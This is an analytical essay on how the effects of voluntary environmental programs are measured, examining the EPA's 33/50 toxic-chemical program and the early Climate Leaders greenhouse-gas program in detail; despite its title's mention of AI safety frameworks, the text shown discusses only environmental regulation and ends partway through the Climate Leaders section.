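# Voluntary environmental programs launched without a disaster, and what their results predict for frontier AI safety frameworks

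## What voluntary environmental programs are and how their effects are measured

A voluntary environmental program is a scheme that firms can freely join or leave and whose goals go beyond what the law requires. Members usually pledge to cut a pollutant, save energy or produce less waste. In return they get public recognition, technical advice, a label for their products or, more rarely, some relief from inspections. Japan had such programs in the 1960s, Europe adopted them in the 1970s, and the United States started its first in 1991. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) estimates that there are perhaps 200 programs in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union.

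Governments like voluntary programs because regulation is expensive and because an agency can often set up a program without going through the legislature. By one estimate, Americans spend about $200 billion a year complying with environmental regulation. It is less clear whether the programs change what firms do, and the answer depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

### The claim under test

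Some scholars hold that industries regulate themselves well only after a disaster. Cutting pollution costs a firm money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that a firm that pays this cost without outside pressure will eventually lose its market to cheaper rivals. After an accident, firms have more reason to pay, because customers, insurers and legislators start to threaten the whole industry.

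Nuclear power is the standard case of an industry regulating itself after a disaster. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes appalling safety practices at American plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards, which he credits largely to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe similar cases in other industries. Maine's lobster industry, for example, began to regulate itself after the fishery had collapsed and important canneries had closed. But they also describe hotel owners at Niagara Falls who agreed to limit development before it had spoiled the view. Perhaps that was easier because every hotel depended on the same waterfall and anyone could see what was happening to it.

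The claim is also ambiguous. A disaster might matter in itself, or it might be only one of several ways to put pressure on firms. Lenox names others: the prospect of regulation, boycotts, lawsuits, and protests that delay permits. If one of these can have the same effect, a program could be strong without an accident behind it. This second reading fits Coglianese and Nash's conclusion that voluntary programs work best under the threat of mandatory regulation.

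Some evidence also counts against the strict form of the claim. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management that was not prompted by any particular accident, and firms that want certification must undergo an outside audit. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. The gain looks small, though, since Coglianese and Nash, who reviewed the same pair's work, report that certified facilities spent on average one week less out of compliance than others.

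### Who runs a program, and what firms get for joining

In a public voluntary program, the government writes the terms and invites firms to sign up. For example, in the 33/50 program, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives and asked them to reduce their companies' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. In a negotiated agreement, government and industry bargain over the terms, often with a threat of regulation if the agreement fails. The agreement may even be a binding contract, as some Dutch covenants are. In a unilateral program, a trade association or the firms themselves write the rules. Examples include Responsible Care in the chemical industry and Sustainable Slopes, the environmental charter of American ski resorts.

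The choice of sponsor affects how much outsiders can learn about a program. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* cites a European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Industry-run programs seem no better. A review of 88 of them found that they typically did not provide for monitoring or public reporting.

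A different division, by incentive, bears more directly on the claim. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, separate three groups:

- Programs with an explicit reward or penalty. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a firm that earns a certificate can delay inspections and possible fines.
- Programs that an industry starts after a disaster, to repair its image. Responsible Care followed the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Here the disaster supplies the penalty.
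- Programs with neither. Vidovic and Khanna put almost all American federal and state programs in this group.

Even programs in this last group can involve rewards and threats. Companies that joined 33/50 received certificates and a mention in EPA reports, which Vidovic and Khanna concede was a reward of a kind. They therefore compared individual plants, which had less to gain from the publicity than their parent companies did. Companies arguably faced a threat as well, because the EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals under the Clean Air Act, according to Coglianese and Nash. A program launched without an accident can therefore still be under pressure, and a fair test of the claim has to distinguish the two.

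### Free-riding when an industry shares one reputation

Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they judge the industry as a whole. Barnett and King measured this by tracking how the share prices of other firms in the same line of business changed in the five days after an accident at an American chemical plant. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost those other firms about 0.3 percent of their share price. In the years after Bhopal, it cost them about 1.1 percent.

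A shared reputation also means that when some firms clean up, all of them look better. A firm can therefore free-ride, benefiting from a program without making the improvements itself, and it can do this in two ways.

A firm that stays out of a program spends nothing on it, yet still escapes regulation if the program leads legislators to hold off. Members can do little about this, because antitrust law stops them from jointly punishing a competitor who won't join. Lenox explains that such programs can survive because some firms would lose so much from regulation or public anger that they benefit from membership even when others free-ride.

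A firm can also join and then do little, because outsiders can see who is a member but cannot easily see what each member does. Heavy polluters may have the most reason to join, since they have the most to hide, a problem economists call adverse selection. A firm may also reduce its efforts once membership protects its reputation, which is called moral hazard. Lenox proposes monitoring members and expelling those who fail to comply.

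Dealing with the outsiders instead takes benefits that only members can enjoy. *Green Clubs* models voluntary programs as clubs whose members share a good reputation that non-members don't get. The more valuable membership is, the more a member gains from it even without doing anything to earn it, so a program that reserves benefits for members needs to check them more strictly.

Free-riding can also occur within a company. The EPA counted a company as a 33/50 participant even if only one of its plants took part. Vidovic and Khanna's sample included 2,034 plants owned by participating companies, but just 126 of the plants had made their own commitments. Delmas and Keller (2005) examined whether free-riding in WasteWise, another EPA program, which aims to reduce municipal solid waste, depends on the resources an organization gives to environmental management and how strongly its upper management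 supports the program.

### A worked example

The program effect is the difference between what members did and what they would have done without the program. Nobody can observe this second quantity, the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. An invented example shows how much the measured effect depends on that estimate.

Suppose that paint makers can join a program to reduce solvent emissions. These are the total emissions of the firms that joined and of those that didn't, in tonnes:

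| | Three years before launch | Year of launch | Three years after launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | 1,250 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Non-members | 1,000 | 900 | 810 |

The simplest method compares members before and after the program's launch. Members went from 1,000 tonnes to 800, a cut of 20 percent, which the sponsor will probably announce. The sponsor could instead announce 36 percent by counting from three years before the launch. Treating the 20 percent cut as the program's effect assumes that members would have stayed at 1,000 tonnes without it.

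But non-members also cut their emissions, by 10 percent. If members would have done the same without the program, they would have reached 900 tonnes anyway, and the program accounts for a cut of 100 tonnes rather than 200.

In the years before the launch, members had already cut their emissions by 20 percent and non-members by 10 percent, so the gap between the groups predates the program. If members had continued at the same rate, they would have reached 800 tonnes, which is what they actually emitted, so the program's effect is zero.

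Self-selection could produce these numbers. Firms choose whether to join a program, so members may differ from other firms before the program has any effect. For example, some firms may have already begun switching to water-based paint because it saved them money, then joined because the program offered them a certificate for something they were doing anyway.

The last calculation isn't always the right one, because it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Members may have run out of easy switches by the year of the launch, and without the program they would have slowed to the pace of everyone else. In that case, 900 tonnes is the better counterfactual and the program did achieve something. The table doesn't contain enough information to show whether this happened.

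Real cases are only slightly more complicated than this example. For 33/50, Harrison applied similar steps to a headline reduction of 55 percent and was left with less than 11 percent. ARET, a Canadian program for toxic substances, let each facility choose any base year after 1987. By the end of 1998 participants had reported a 67 percent cut, but roughly half of it had happened before the program began in 1994.

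Regulation introduced at the same time as a program can distort estimates of the program's effect just as badly. Harrison describes Canada's public inventory of toxic releases, which many people credited with shaming firms into cleaning up. Among facilities that reported every year, on-site releases fell by 37 percent. More than half of the total reduction came from a single Quebec plant targeted by government enforcement, and much of the rest came from pulp and paper mills, which faced new discharge rules. Excluding that plant and those mills, releases rose by 7 percent.

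Self-selection can also hide a real effect. Harrison discusses an argument from the literature on energy conservation programs that the people who join may be those who need the most help and would otherwise have done less than non-members. She thinks this applies mainly to programs that pay subsidies, and that programs offering only recognition are more likely to look better than they are. Comparing members with non-members is also less reliable if the program makes non-members worry about regulation and cut their emissions too, because their emissions then no longer show what would have happened without the program.

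A program's total effect depends on how many members it has, as well as its effect on each one. The EPA's Performance Track program had about 575 members at its peak, when hundreds of thousands of facilities could have joined. A program that is better than doing nothing may still be worse than a regulation would have been. Harrison regards the comparison with regulation as the most difficult to make, but it is the relevant one when a government is choosing between the two.

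### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

**Difference-in-differences** takes the change among members and subtracts the change among non-members over the same period. In the paint example, that gives 20 minus 10, or 10 percentage points. The method removes the effect of anything that affects both groups alike, such as a recession. It works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the program, so careful researchers check whether they moved in parallel before the launch. In the paint example, the groups were already on different trends by then.

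**Matching** pairs each member with a non-member that resembles it in traits such as size, products and past emissions. Among the paint makers, a good match for a member would be a non-member that had also been cutting emissions by 20 percent. The weakness is that researchers can match only on recorded data, and no database shows whether a plant manager had already ordered new equipment.

**Selection correction** tries to account for those unrecorded reasons. The researcher first estimates how likely each firm was to join, given its size, pollution, inspection history and similar factors. The researcher then uses this estimate to calculate a correction term, which represents whatever else inclined the firm to join, and adds it to the main comparison. To be convincing, the method should include a factor that affects whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on its emissions, and such factors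 are hard to find. A related method uses the predicted chance of joining in place of actual membership. Vidovic and Khanna applied it to plants, relying partly on whether the EPA had invited the parent company in its first wave of letters. They also relied on the change in the plant's emissions before the program, which is more debatable because past cuts may well predict future ones.

**Panel models with past emissions** follow the same plants year after year. Stripped down, the equation is:

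emissions this year = *a* × emissions last year + *d* × membership + other measured influences + a fixed term for each plant + chance

The program effect is *d*. The model includes last year's emissions, which reflect much of the plant's history, so *d* should measure only a departure from where the plant was already heading. The fixed term accounts for lasting characteristics of the plant, such as an old building. Those characteristics also affected last year's emissions, so an ordinary regression would not properly separate the two effects. Researchers therefore use emissions from earlier years to isolate the part that carries over from one year to the next.

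None of these methods is decisive. Vidovic and Khanna list three earlier studies that found 33/50 effective and three that did not. The quality of the data matters at least as much as the statistics. Studies of 33/50 can use the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which American industrial facilities must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, so a firm can't withhold its figures in a bad year. But it can estimate its releases instead of measuring them, and a change in the estimate may look like a change in pollution. Most other programs have no comparable data on non-members.

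Ideally, Harrison would have new programs exclude a randomly chosen group of firms. The behavior of those firms would show fairly directly what the eligible firms would have done without the program.

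## The EPA's 33/50 program for toxic chemicals

The 33/50 program was the EPA's first formal attempt to persuade companies to cut pollution voluntarily. It was named for its goals, which were to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995, from 1988 levels. The list included metals such as lead, mercury and cadmium, and solvents such as benzene and toluene. According to *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016), the EPA chose hazardous chemicals that industry released in large quantities, and it believed companies could find ways to release less of them.

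### How the program worked

In early 1991 the EPA invited the companies with the largest releases to join. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, count 509 companies in this group, which accounted for over three quarters of the releases in 1988. The EPA invited another 4,534 companies that July and more in later years, bringing the total invited to 10,167. About one in eight accepted, giving the program 1,294 members.

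The biggest polluters were much more likely to join. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008), a preliminary conference draft, reports that about 64 percent of the first group joined, compared with 15 percent of the second. As a result, members accounted for 58.8 percent of releases in 1990, even though most invited companies did not join.

A company that joined had to file a plan for reducing its releases. It didn't have to set a numerical target, though more than 82 percent of members did, and the EPA could not enforce these targets. A company could also ignore the invitation, or join and later drop out, without penalty. Members got some technical assistance and public recognition. The recognition may not have been worth much because, as Innes and Sam point out, even a researcher had to make an effort to find out which companies belonged.

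The goals applied to the whole country and not to each member, so the EPA could reach them without members doing anything unusual, as long as releases were falling everywhere. The EPA announced that it had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3 percent and non-members' by 42.9 percent. Releases of the many other chemicals that companies had to report fell by 25.3 percent.

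Members did better than non-members, and releases of the listed chemicals fell faster than releases of other chemicals, which suggests the program helped. But it didn't cause all of the decline, because some of it happened before the program started and other laws would have produced some of it anyway.

### Cuts made before the program began

The EPA launched the program in 1991 but counted reductions from 1988. In Bi and Khanna's data, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 29.5 percent between 1988 and 1991. The goal for 1992 was 33 percent, so the country had nearly reached it before the program could have had much effect. By 1995 the decline since 1988 had grown to 57.6 percent, which means that about half of it came before or during the year of the launch. (The same draft repeats an EPA figure that places 72 percent of the decline after 1991. The two don't fit together.)

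The early baseline also gave some companies an easy reason to join. A company that had halved its releases in 1989 could sign up in 1991 and receive a certificate for reductions it had already made.

Innes and Sam looked for this and did not find it. In their sample, the companies that joined had cut their releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while the companies that stayed out had cut theirs by 35.5 percent. In their statistical model, companies that had cut less were also somewhat more likely to join, but this result is significant in only one of the two versions that include earlier cuts. Perhaps companies with more left to cut had more to gain from the EPA's technical help.

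Vidovic and Khanna got mixed results on the same question. Among the plants of publicly listed member companies, earlier cuts did not predict which plants made their own commitments. In a larger sample of 8,583 plants, those that had cut more beforehand were more likely to commit. Among companies, earlier cuts predicted joining, but they no longer did once Vidovic and Khanna controlled for whether the EPA had invited the company in the first wave.

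The EPA invited the largest polluters first, which probably explains this last result, because a large polluter can cut a lot of pounds without cutting a large share of its releases. In Innes and Sam's sample, future members had cut about three times as many toxicity-weighted pounds as other companies, but a smaller percentage of their releases. So it seems unlikely that most companies joined to claim credit for old cuts. But the 1988 baseline inflated the headline result whatever their motives were.

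### Cuts that other laws encouraged

Two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required countries to phase them out by 1996, so companies had to stop using them whether or not they joined 33/50. The two made up about 14 percent of releases of the 17 chemicals in 1988. Their releases fell by 86 percent during the program, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent, according to Bi and Khanna. Based on those figures, the phase-out contributed roughly a quarter of the total decline.

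Regulation of the other chemicals was further off. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act classified the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, and companies expected the EPA to impose technology standards on them from about 2000. The EPA would base those standards on what the best plants were already achieving. A company that cut releases early could avoid some of the later cost and might even influence the standard. Plants where hazardous air pollutants made up a larger share of releases did make bigger cuts afterwards.

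Neither law easily explains why members cut more than non-members, because both laws applied to everyone. Bi and Khanna also estimated the program's effect separately for the ozone-depleting chemicals and the other 15, and found effects of about the same size, so members don't seem to have simply taken credit for the phase-out. The threat of future standards is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it was greatest for the biggest polluters, which were also the companies most likely to join.

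### How the sample changes the comparison

Comparisons of members with non-members during the program give different results depending on which companies or plants are included. Vidovic and Khanna report five such comparisons, all covering 1991 to 1995. In the rows about plants, "members" are plants that made their own commitment to the EPA.

| Sample | Members' cut | Non-members' cut | Gap in percentage points |
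| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies in the EPA's data (1,287 members, 6,143 others) | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
| Publicly listed companies (197 members, 171 others) | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |
| Plants of listed member companies (126 members, 1,908 others) | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 |
| Plants of all member companies (1,060 members, 5,751 others) | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 |
| Plants of any company, where complete data exist (792 members, 7,791 others) | 50.9% | 38.6% | 12.3 |

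In the first two rows, members cut by about 42 percent in both samples, while listed non-members cut by 43.6 percent and the full group of non-members by only 30.4 percent. The gap of 11.4 points in the full data may therefore have little to do with the program. Members tended to be large companies, which may have been cutting anyway because regulators and the public watch them more closely.

This is a good argument for comparing listed companies with each other, but that comparison leaves out most of the companies in the program. If 33/50 mainly helped private companies that had never planned a reduction, a sample of listed companies would miss the effect. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that their listed sample may not be representative, which is why they also analyzed the larger sample.

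The comparison of plants within listed member companies, where the gap is 3.5 points, can also understate the program's effect, because a company's pledge covered the company as a whole. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that a company that kept its word would have to cut its emissions even if none of its plants had made a separate commitment. If a company with eight plants gets two of them to commit and then finds the cheapest reductions at a third, the third plant's cut counts toward the comparison group and makes the program look weaker than it was. The comparison has the advantage that both groups of plants answer to head offices that joined the program, but it tests only whether a plant's own commitment made a difference. A program could reduce pollution even if those commitments made no difference.

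### The studies that found little or no effect

Raw comparisons can't separate the program's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, so researchers used regressions. In the earliest prominent study, Khanna and Damon (1999) looked at chemical companies from 1989 to 1993, estimated how likely each one was to join, and used that estimate to explain its releases. They found that the program reduced releases by a statistically significant amount, though Innes and Sam put the reduction at less than 19 percent.

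In 2007 Vidovic and Neha Khanna repeated the analysis for more industries and for 1991 to 1995. According to Bi and Madhu Khanna, the effect disappeared once the model accounted for cuts made before the program and for year-to-year changes common to all companies. (Madhu Khanna also co-wrote the 1999 study.) If that is right, the 1999 study credited the program with a decline that was also happening outside it.

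Gamper-Rabindran (2006) compared plants by how much their releases changed from before the program to after it. She left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and weighted the rest by toxicity, which matters because a company could meet a target in pounds by cutting the least dangerous chemicals. Her results varied by industry and by whether the chemicals went into the air, the water or elsewhere. Bi and Khanna describe this as mixed evidence, but Vidovic and Khanna count the study among those that found the program ineffective.

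She had no data on which plants had committed, so she treated every plant of a member company as a participant. This probably matters a lot, because in Bi and Khanna's data only 1,033 of the more than 5,800 plants owned by member companies had committed. If her data were similar, more than four fifths of the plants she counted as participants had made no commitment of their own.

Vidovic and Khanna's later study, which included 126 committed plants, avoids this problem. They used a panel model with past emissions and concluded that participation was not associated with lower releases in any of their models. Their estimates are less clear than this suggests. In two of the three main models, participation is associated with releases a little over 40 percent lower, but the estimates are very imprecise. The first model's 95 percent range runs from a cut of about 75 percent to an increase of about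 30 percent. In the third model, which also accounts for inspections, the estimated cut is about 57 percent and is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Vidovic and Khanna found no clear effect of participation, which doesn't quite support their conclusion that it made no difference "in all cases." With so few committed plants, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Their larger sample, which has 792 committed plants, shows no significant effect in any model, but those estimates are even less precise.

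They did find fairly consistently that releases fell at both kinds of plants for reasons outside the model. This supports the view that much of the decline would have happened without 33/50.

### The strongest evidence that the program worked

The best case for the program comes from Innes and Sam. They studied 319 listed manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995, all of which the EPA had invited to join in 1991. Their model accounts for lasting differences between companies, changes common to all of them in a given year, and unrecorded reasons for joining. Unlike earlier researchers, they estimated a separate effect for each year of the program.

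They measured releases in millions of pounds, weighted by toxicity. In their preferred model, joining lowered a company's annual releases by 0.348 in 1992. The additional changes in the following years were a fall of 0.008 in 1993, a rise of 0.014 in 1994 and a fall of 0.065 in 1995, none of them distinguishable from zero. Adding the four together gives a reduction of 0.407. The average member released 0.897 in 1990, so the program cut its releases by about 45 percent, and about 85 percent of that cut came in the first year. (Across their models, the first year's share ranges from 70 to 85 percent.)

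This is a large effect, and the obvious objections don't rule it out. The model includes the years before the program and accounts for the general decline that seems to have skewed the 1999 study's results. The result also held under other methods and when releases were not weighted for toxicity.

The size of the effect is still surprising. In the same sample, the average member cut its releases by 50.4 percent between 1991 and 1995, and the average non-member by 33.9 percent. If the program caused a cut of 45 percent, members would have cut their releases very little without it, while non-members cut theirs by a third. That could be true if the biggest polluters found it hardest to reduce their releases.

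Part of the explanation may be that the model measures changes in pounds instead of percentages. In 1990, the average member released 0.897 million weighted pounds and the average non-member 0.116 million. If the program had no effect and every company cut its releases by a third, the average member's releases would fall by about 0.30 million pounds and the average non-member's by about 0.04 million. The model allows for a yearly change common to all companies, but only if it is the same number of pounds for each, so the estimated effect of the program could include the 0.26 million difference. Innes and Sam's other controls may remove some of this error. The error also doesn't explain why the effect is so concentrated in 1992, because a general decline would probably have continued through the later years.

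The timing of the cuts does not settle whether the program caused them. Companies drew up their reduction plans when they joined, so a large cut the next year could mean that planning led them to notice cheap improvements. But a company that had already ordered new equipment in 1990 could write it into its plan in 1991 and report the savings in 1992. In the model, this would be indistinguishable from a large first-year effect of the program. The correction for self-selection is meant to deal with such cases, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

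Bi and Khanna found that plants that joined in 1991 cut their releases much faster than other plants, whereas those that joined later showed no detectable benefit. Bi and Khanna suggest that late joiners could enjoy the reputation 33/50 had already earned without doing much themselves, which is the free-riding that theories of self-regulation predict. However, the early joiners were also the largest polluters and had the most bad publicity to overcome.

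### Fewer inspections for members

Besides estimating the program's effect, Innes and Sam asked why companies joined. The EPA said in 1992 that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from inspections and companies that declined would get no extra attention. Innes and Sam suspected that regulators were rewarding members anyway.

Innes and Sam found that a company that had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join, which Innes and Sam interpret as an attempt to prevent stricter regulation. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, so appealing to environmentally conscious shoppers doesn't seem to have been an important motive.

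By 1995, membership had made a company's plants 44 percent less likely to face an enforcement action. The estimated reductions for 1993 and 1994 are much smaller and could be due to chance.

Innes and Sam report a 37 percent reduction in inspections in their results and a 26 percent reduction in their conclusion. Neither figure is a mistake, because they come from different models, but either could mislead readers who see only that one. The 37 percent is the fall in the number of inspections at a plant, and the 26 percent is the fall in the chance that a plant gets any inspection in a given year. The estimates for the chance of inspection are steadier, at 21 percent in 1993, 21 percent in 1994 and 26 percent in 1995. The estimates for the number of inspections are 26, 16 and 37 percent in the same years.

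The raw data show a similar but weaker pattern. The share of members' plants inspected in a given year fell from 32.3 percent before the program to 30.2 percent during it, while for non-members' plants it rose from 25.4 to 28.2 percent. But the average number of inspections per plant rose by the same small amount in both groups. The estimated fall in the number of inspections therefore depends on the model's adjustments, especially for company size, because regulators were paying more attention to large companies in those years.

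Membership reduced inspections even after Innes and Sam accounted for each plant's past releases, which they included in case regulators were simply leaving cleaner plants alone. They estimate that lower releases reduced inspections by 6.4 percent on top of membership's direct effect.

If they are right, 33/50 had a more valuable reward than a certificate, so Vidovic and Khanna are wrong to classify it as a program with neither a reward nor a penalty. The program's success would also prove something different, since companies may have cut pollution partly because they had to deal with inspectors who had something to offer them. A program run by a trade association, or by an agency without enforcement powers, could not copy this.

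If an agency inspects members less often, it may catch fewer violations. Innes and Sam found no significant link between inspections and releases of the 33/50 chemicals, but they did not test whether members became more careless about anything else.

### Why the regressions still disagree

One reason is that researchers define "participant" differently. In their 2008 draft, Bi and Khanna analyzed 12,463 plants, of which 860 had committed to the program, and found that releases fell 35 percent faster per year at the committed plants. When they counted every plant of a member company as a participant, the difference shrank to about 6 percent. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna 2012), also reports that participants cut releases significantly faster and that the effect is weaker when the data record only which companies joined.

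If only one plant in six commits and the other five carry on as before, averaging over all six will hide most of the change at the first. This helps explain why some studies of companies found small effects or none.

It can't explain everything, however, because Vidovic and Khanna also knew which plants had committed. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, they found weak evidence that participating plants had increased their releases, the opposite of Bi and Khanna's result. The two datasets were much the same, so the results probably depend on small choices about which plants to include.

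To correct for self-selection, researchers have mostly relied on two factors: whether the EPA invited a company early, and how much the company had cut its releases before the program began. Bi and Khanna tested the earlier cuts and rejected them because they were related to later changes in releases, apart from any effect of joining the program. Vidovic and Khanna relied partly on the earlier cuts, although their main models passed a similar test. An early invitation is also imperfect, because the EPA sent its first letters to the largest polluters, which had other reasons to clean up, such as bad publicity and the prospect of new air standards.

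Bi and Khanna's estimate also looks too large. In their example, a plant that released 109,000 pounds in 1990 would have released 19,000 pounds in 1995 as a participant, a cut of 83 percent, and 39,000 pounds if it had followed the path of non-participants. But the 792 committed plants in Vidovic and Khanna's larger sample, which comes from the same sources, cut their releases by 50.9 percent between 1991 and 1995. Bi and Khanna may still be right about the direction of the effect.

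The raw gaps between members and non-members are a rough check on all these estimates. In the larger samples, members' cuts were 11 to 13 percentage points larger than non-members'. The program's effect could be far bigger than that only if members would otherwise have done worse than non-members, which is possible because many were heavy polluters with a history of enforcement actions. The effect could be much smaller if large companies were already cleaning up faster than small ones, as the figures for listed companies suggest. The program seems most likely to have had a modest effect, mostly among the companies that joined first, but the evidence doesn't rule out an effect of zero.

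### What members did after the program ended

The EPA closed the program in 1995. Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants until 2013 and estimate that participation reduced toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals by as much as 66 percent during the program and by another 20 to 30 percent afterwards. But Bi and Khanna, who studied the years immediately after 1995, found no evidence of a continuing effect.

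Hoang and colleagues also looked at 579 chemicals not on the program's list. Participants cut releases of these chemicals by as much as 27 percent during the program and by up to 60 percent after it. Hoang and colleagues treat this as a spillover, because a company that has learned to replace one solvent can use the same skills on another.

Members also cut their releases of chemicals outside the program, but this could reflect self-selection as easily as spillover. Companies that were going to clean up anyway would have cut those releases too. Oddly, the largest effect on these chemicals came after the program had closed. A spillover might grow as new habits spread through a company, but a lasting difference between members and other companies would produce the same pattern.

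The program rewarded all reductions equally, however members achieved them, but the EPA preferred source reduction, which means producing less pollution in the first place. The Eaton Corporation, for example, set out to replace the chlorinated solvents it used to clean metal parts. The EPA ranks recycling next, then burning waste for energy, then treatment, which destroys or stabilizes a chemical that the plant has already produced.

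*How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) compared the use of source reduction and treatment at about 12,000 plants. While the program was running, participation raised the chance that a plant adopted source reduction for the listed chemicals by 9 percentage points and the chance that it used treatment by 35 points. Between 1996 and 2004, after the program ended, participants were 5 points less likely than comparable plants to adopt new source reduction, but they were still 31 points more likely to use treatment, the method the EPA liked least.

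The same doubt about self-selection applies to these results, because the changes for unlisted chemicals were similar in size. McGuire and colleagues also had no data on these methods from before the program, so they couldn't check whether future members already used them more. They knew how many pounds of chemicals each plant recycled, burned for energy or treated, but they couldn't show how much source reduction contributed, because nobody can observe how much pollution it prevented.

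The evidence on innovation is even less encouraging, with little to suggest that a few years in 33/50 turned companies into lasting environmental innovators. Hoang and colleagues report that a 2013 study by Innes, Sam and a co-author found that participation reduced patenting after 1995. Because patents miss many practical improvements, such as a better way of cleaning a tank, Hoang and colleagues counted source reduction activities instead. They found that participants adopted more of these even after 1995, though the difference faded with time. Their published results for 1996 to 2004, however, show no such advantage.

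### The disaster behind the data

No accident prompted the EPA to launch 33/50, so it counts as a non-crisis program. But it could hardly have existed without the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which did follow a disaster. Congress created the TRI in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and a smaller leak in 1985 at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia.

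The EPA used the TRI to decide which companies to invite, set the 1988 baseline and measure progress. Companies had to report to the TRI whether or not they joined 33/50, so it made up for much of the monitoring the program itself lacked.

The TRI may also have reduced pollution directly. Its first figures became public in 1989 and drew a lot of unwelcome attention to the companies at the top of the lists. Vidovic and Khanna suggest that this publicity caused some of the reductions during the program. That would help explain why non-members cut their releases by 30 to 44 percent. Publicity explains the gap between members and non-members less well, because both had to report, though the large polluters that the EPA invited first surely got the most attention.

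This makes 33/50 a less useful test than it first appears of the claim that self-regulation needs a disaster. If the program worked, a defender of the claim can reply that it depended on a law Congress would probably not have passed without Bhopal. That reply has some force, but it also weakens the claim, because the law applied to companies in dozens of industries that had nothing to do with Bhopal. These companies all had to report publicly, and a legislature can require that without waiting for an accident.

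## The EPA's Climate Leaders program

The EPA could measure the results of 33/50 with the Toxics Release Inventory. It had nothing similar for Climate Leaders, the program it launched in February 2002 to reduce greenhouse gases, because no general rule required American companies to report these emissions until 2010. A company that joined therefore had to start by finding out how much it emitted.

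No accident prompted Climate Leaders, and its members faced a weaker threat of regulation than companies in 33/50 had. The Bush administration was promoting voluntary programs as an alternative to mandatory cuts, according to *Climate Change* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. The administration aimed to reduce the country's emissions intensity, meaning emissions per dollar of economic output, by 18 percent between 2002 and 2012. Climate Leaders is in principle a better test than 33/50 of what companies will do without a disaster or much pressure from government, but there is little evidence on whether it reduced emissions.

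### What members undertook

Joining was free and required a one-page agreement. According to the EPA's *Frequent Questions*, a guide for interested companies, a member then had to inventory its emissions of six greenhouse gases across the whole company and write a plan for collecting the data. It also had to agree on a reduction goal with the EPA, report its emissions every year, and publicize its membership, goal and achievements. Most members had about a year to complete the inventory and another year to set the goal. Companies that emitted 10,000 tons or less a year had half as long.

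A company's goal had to cover at least all of its American operations and run for five to ten years. The EPA compared each goal with a forecast for the company's industry and expected the goal to be markedly better. This gave the program a rough counterfactual, which 33/50 had lacked. But the forecast described an average company, and companies that volunteer for a climate program may not be average. A company that already planned to outperform its industry could submit that plan as its goal without changing anything it did.

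The EPA also tried to stop members from taking credit for emissions cuts they had already made, as companies could in 33/50. It told them to measure from the most recent year for which they had data, and it checked that they weren't reducing emissions simply by shrinking or outsourcing. A member that sold a factory had to recalculate its earlier emissions without it.

The rule on starting years worked only partly. Of the 38 goals that GAO lists, 22 have a starting year of 2000 or 2001, before the program existed. This head start was still shorter than the three years companies had in 33/50.

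In return, members got up to 60 hours of free expert help with their inventories (GAO puts it at 80) and up to 10 hours a year after that. The EPA promoted them in press releases, case studies and advertisements, and let them use the program's logo in their marketing. The EPA's *Partner Recognition* adds that an official at members' meetings recognized those that had reached a milestone. It isn't clear whether members also faced fewer inspections for other kinds of pollution, as members of 33/50 seem to have.

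### How far members had got by November 2005

GAO counted 74 members in November 2005, nearly four years after the launch. Many were behind schedule.

| Step | When the EPA expected it | Progress by November 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory for the starting year | Within about one year of joining | 61 members had submitted one; the EPA had approved 11 |
| Plan for managing the inventory | Within about one year | 60 had submitted a draft or chosen an outside verifier |
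| Reduction goal | Within about two years | 38 had set one |
| Annual reports | Every year | 10 of the 11 members with approved inventories had reported through 2004 |

The inventories caused much of the delay. Some companies had never measured their emissions and had no system for doing so. The EPA also finished its reporting guidelines late, in April 2004, more than two years after it began recruiting. Members took an average of two years to complete their inventories, or one year counting from the release of the guidelines.

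The EPA had approved only 11 inventories, so at least 27 of the 38 members with goals had set them before the EPA approved their starting figures. This may not have mattered much. An official told GAO that first drafts usually covered about 95 percent of a company's emissions, and the errors the EPA found on site visits were mostly small, such as forgetting the propane in forklifts. Six members chose third-party verification, and the EPA reviewed the rest itself.

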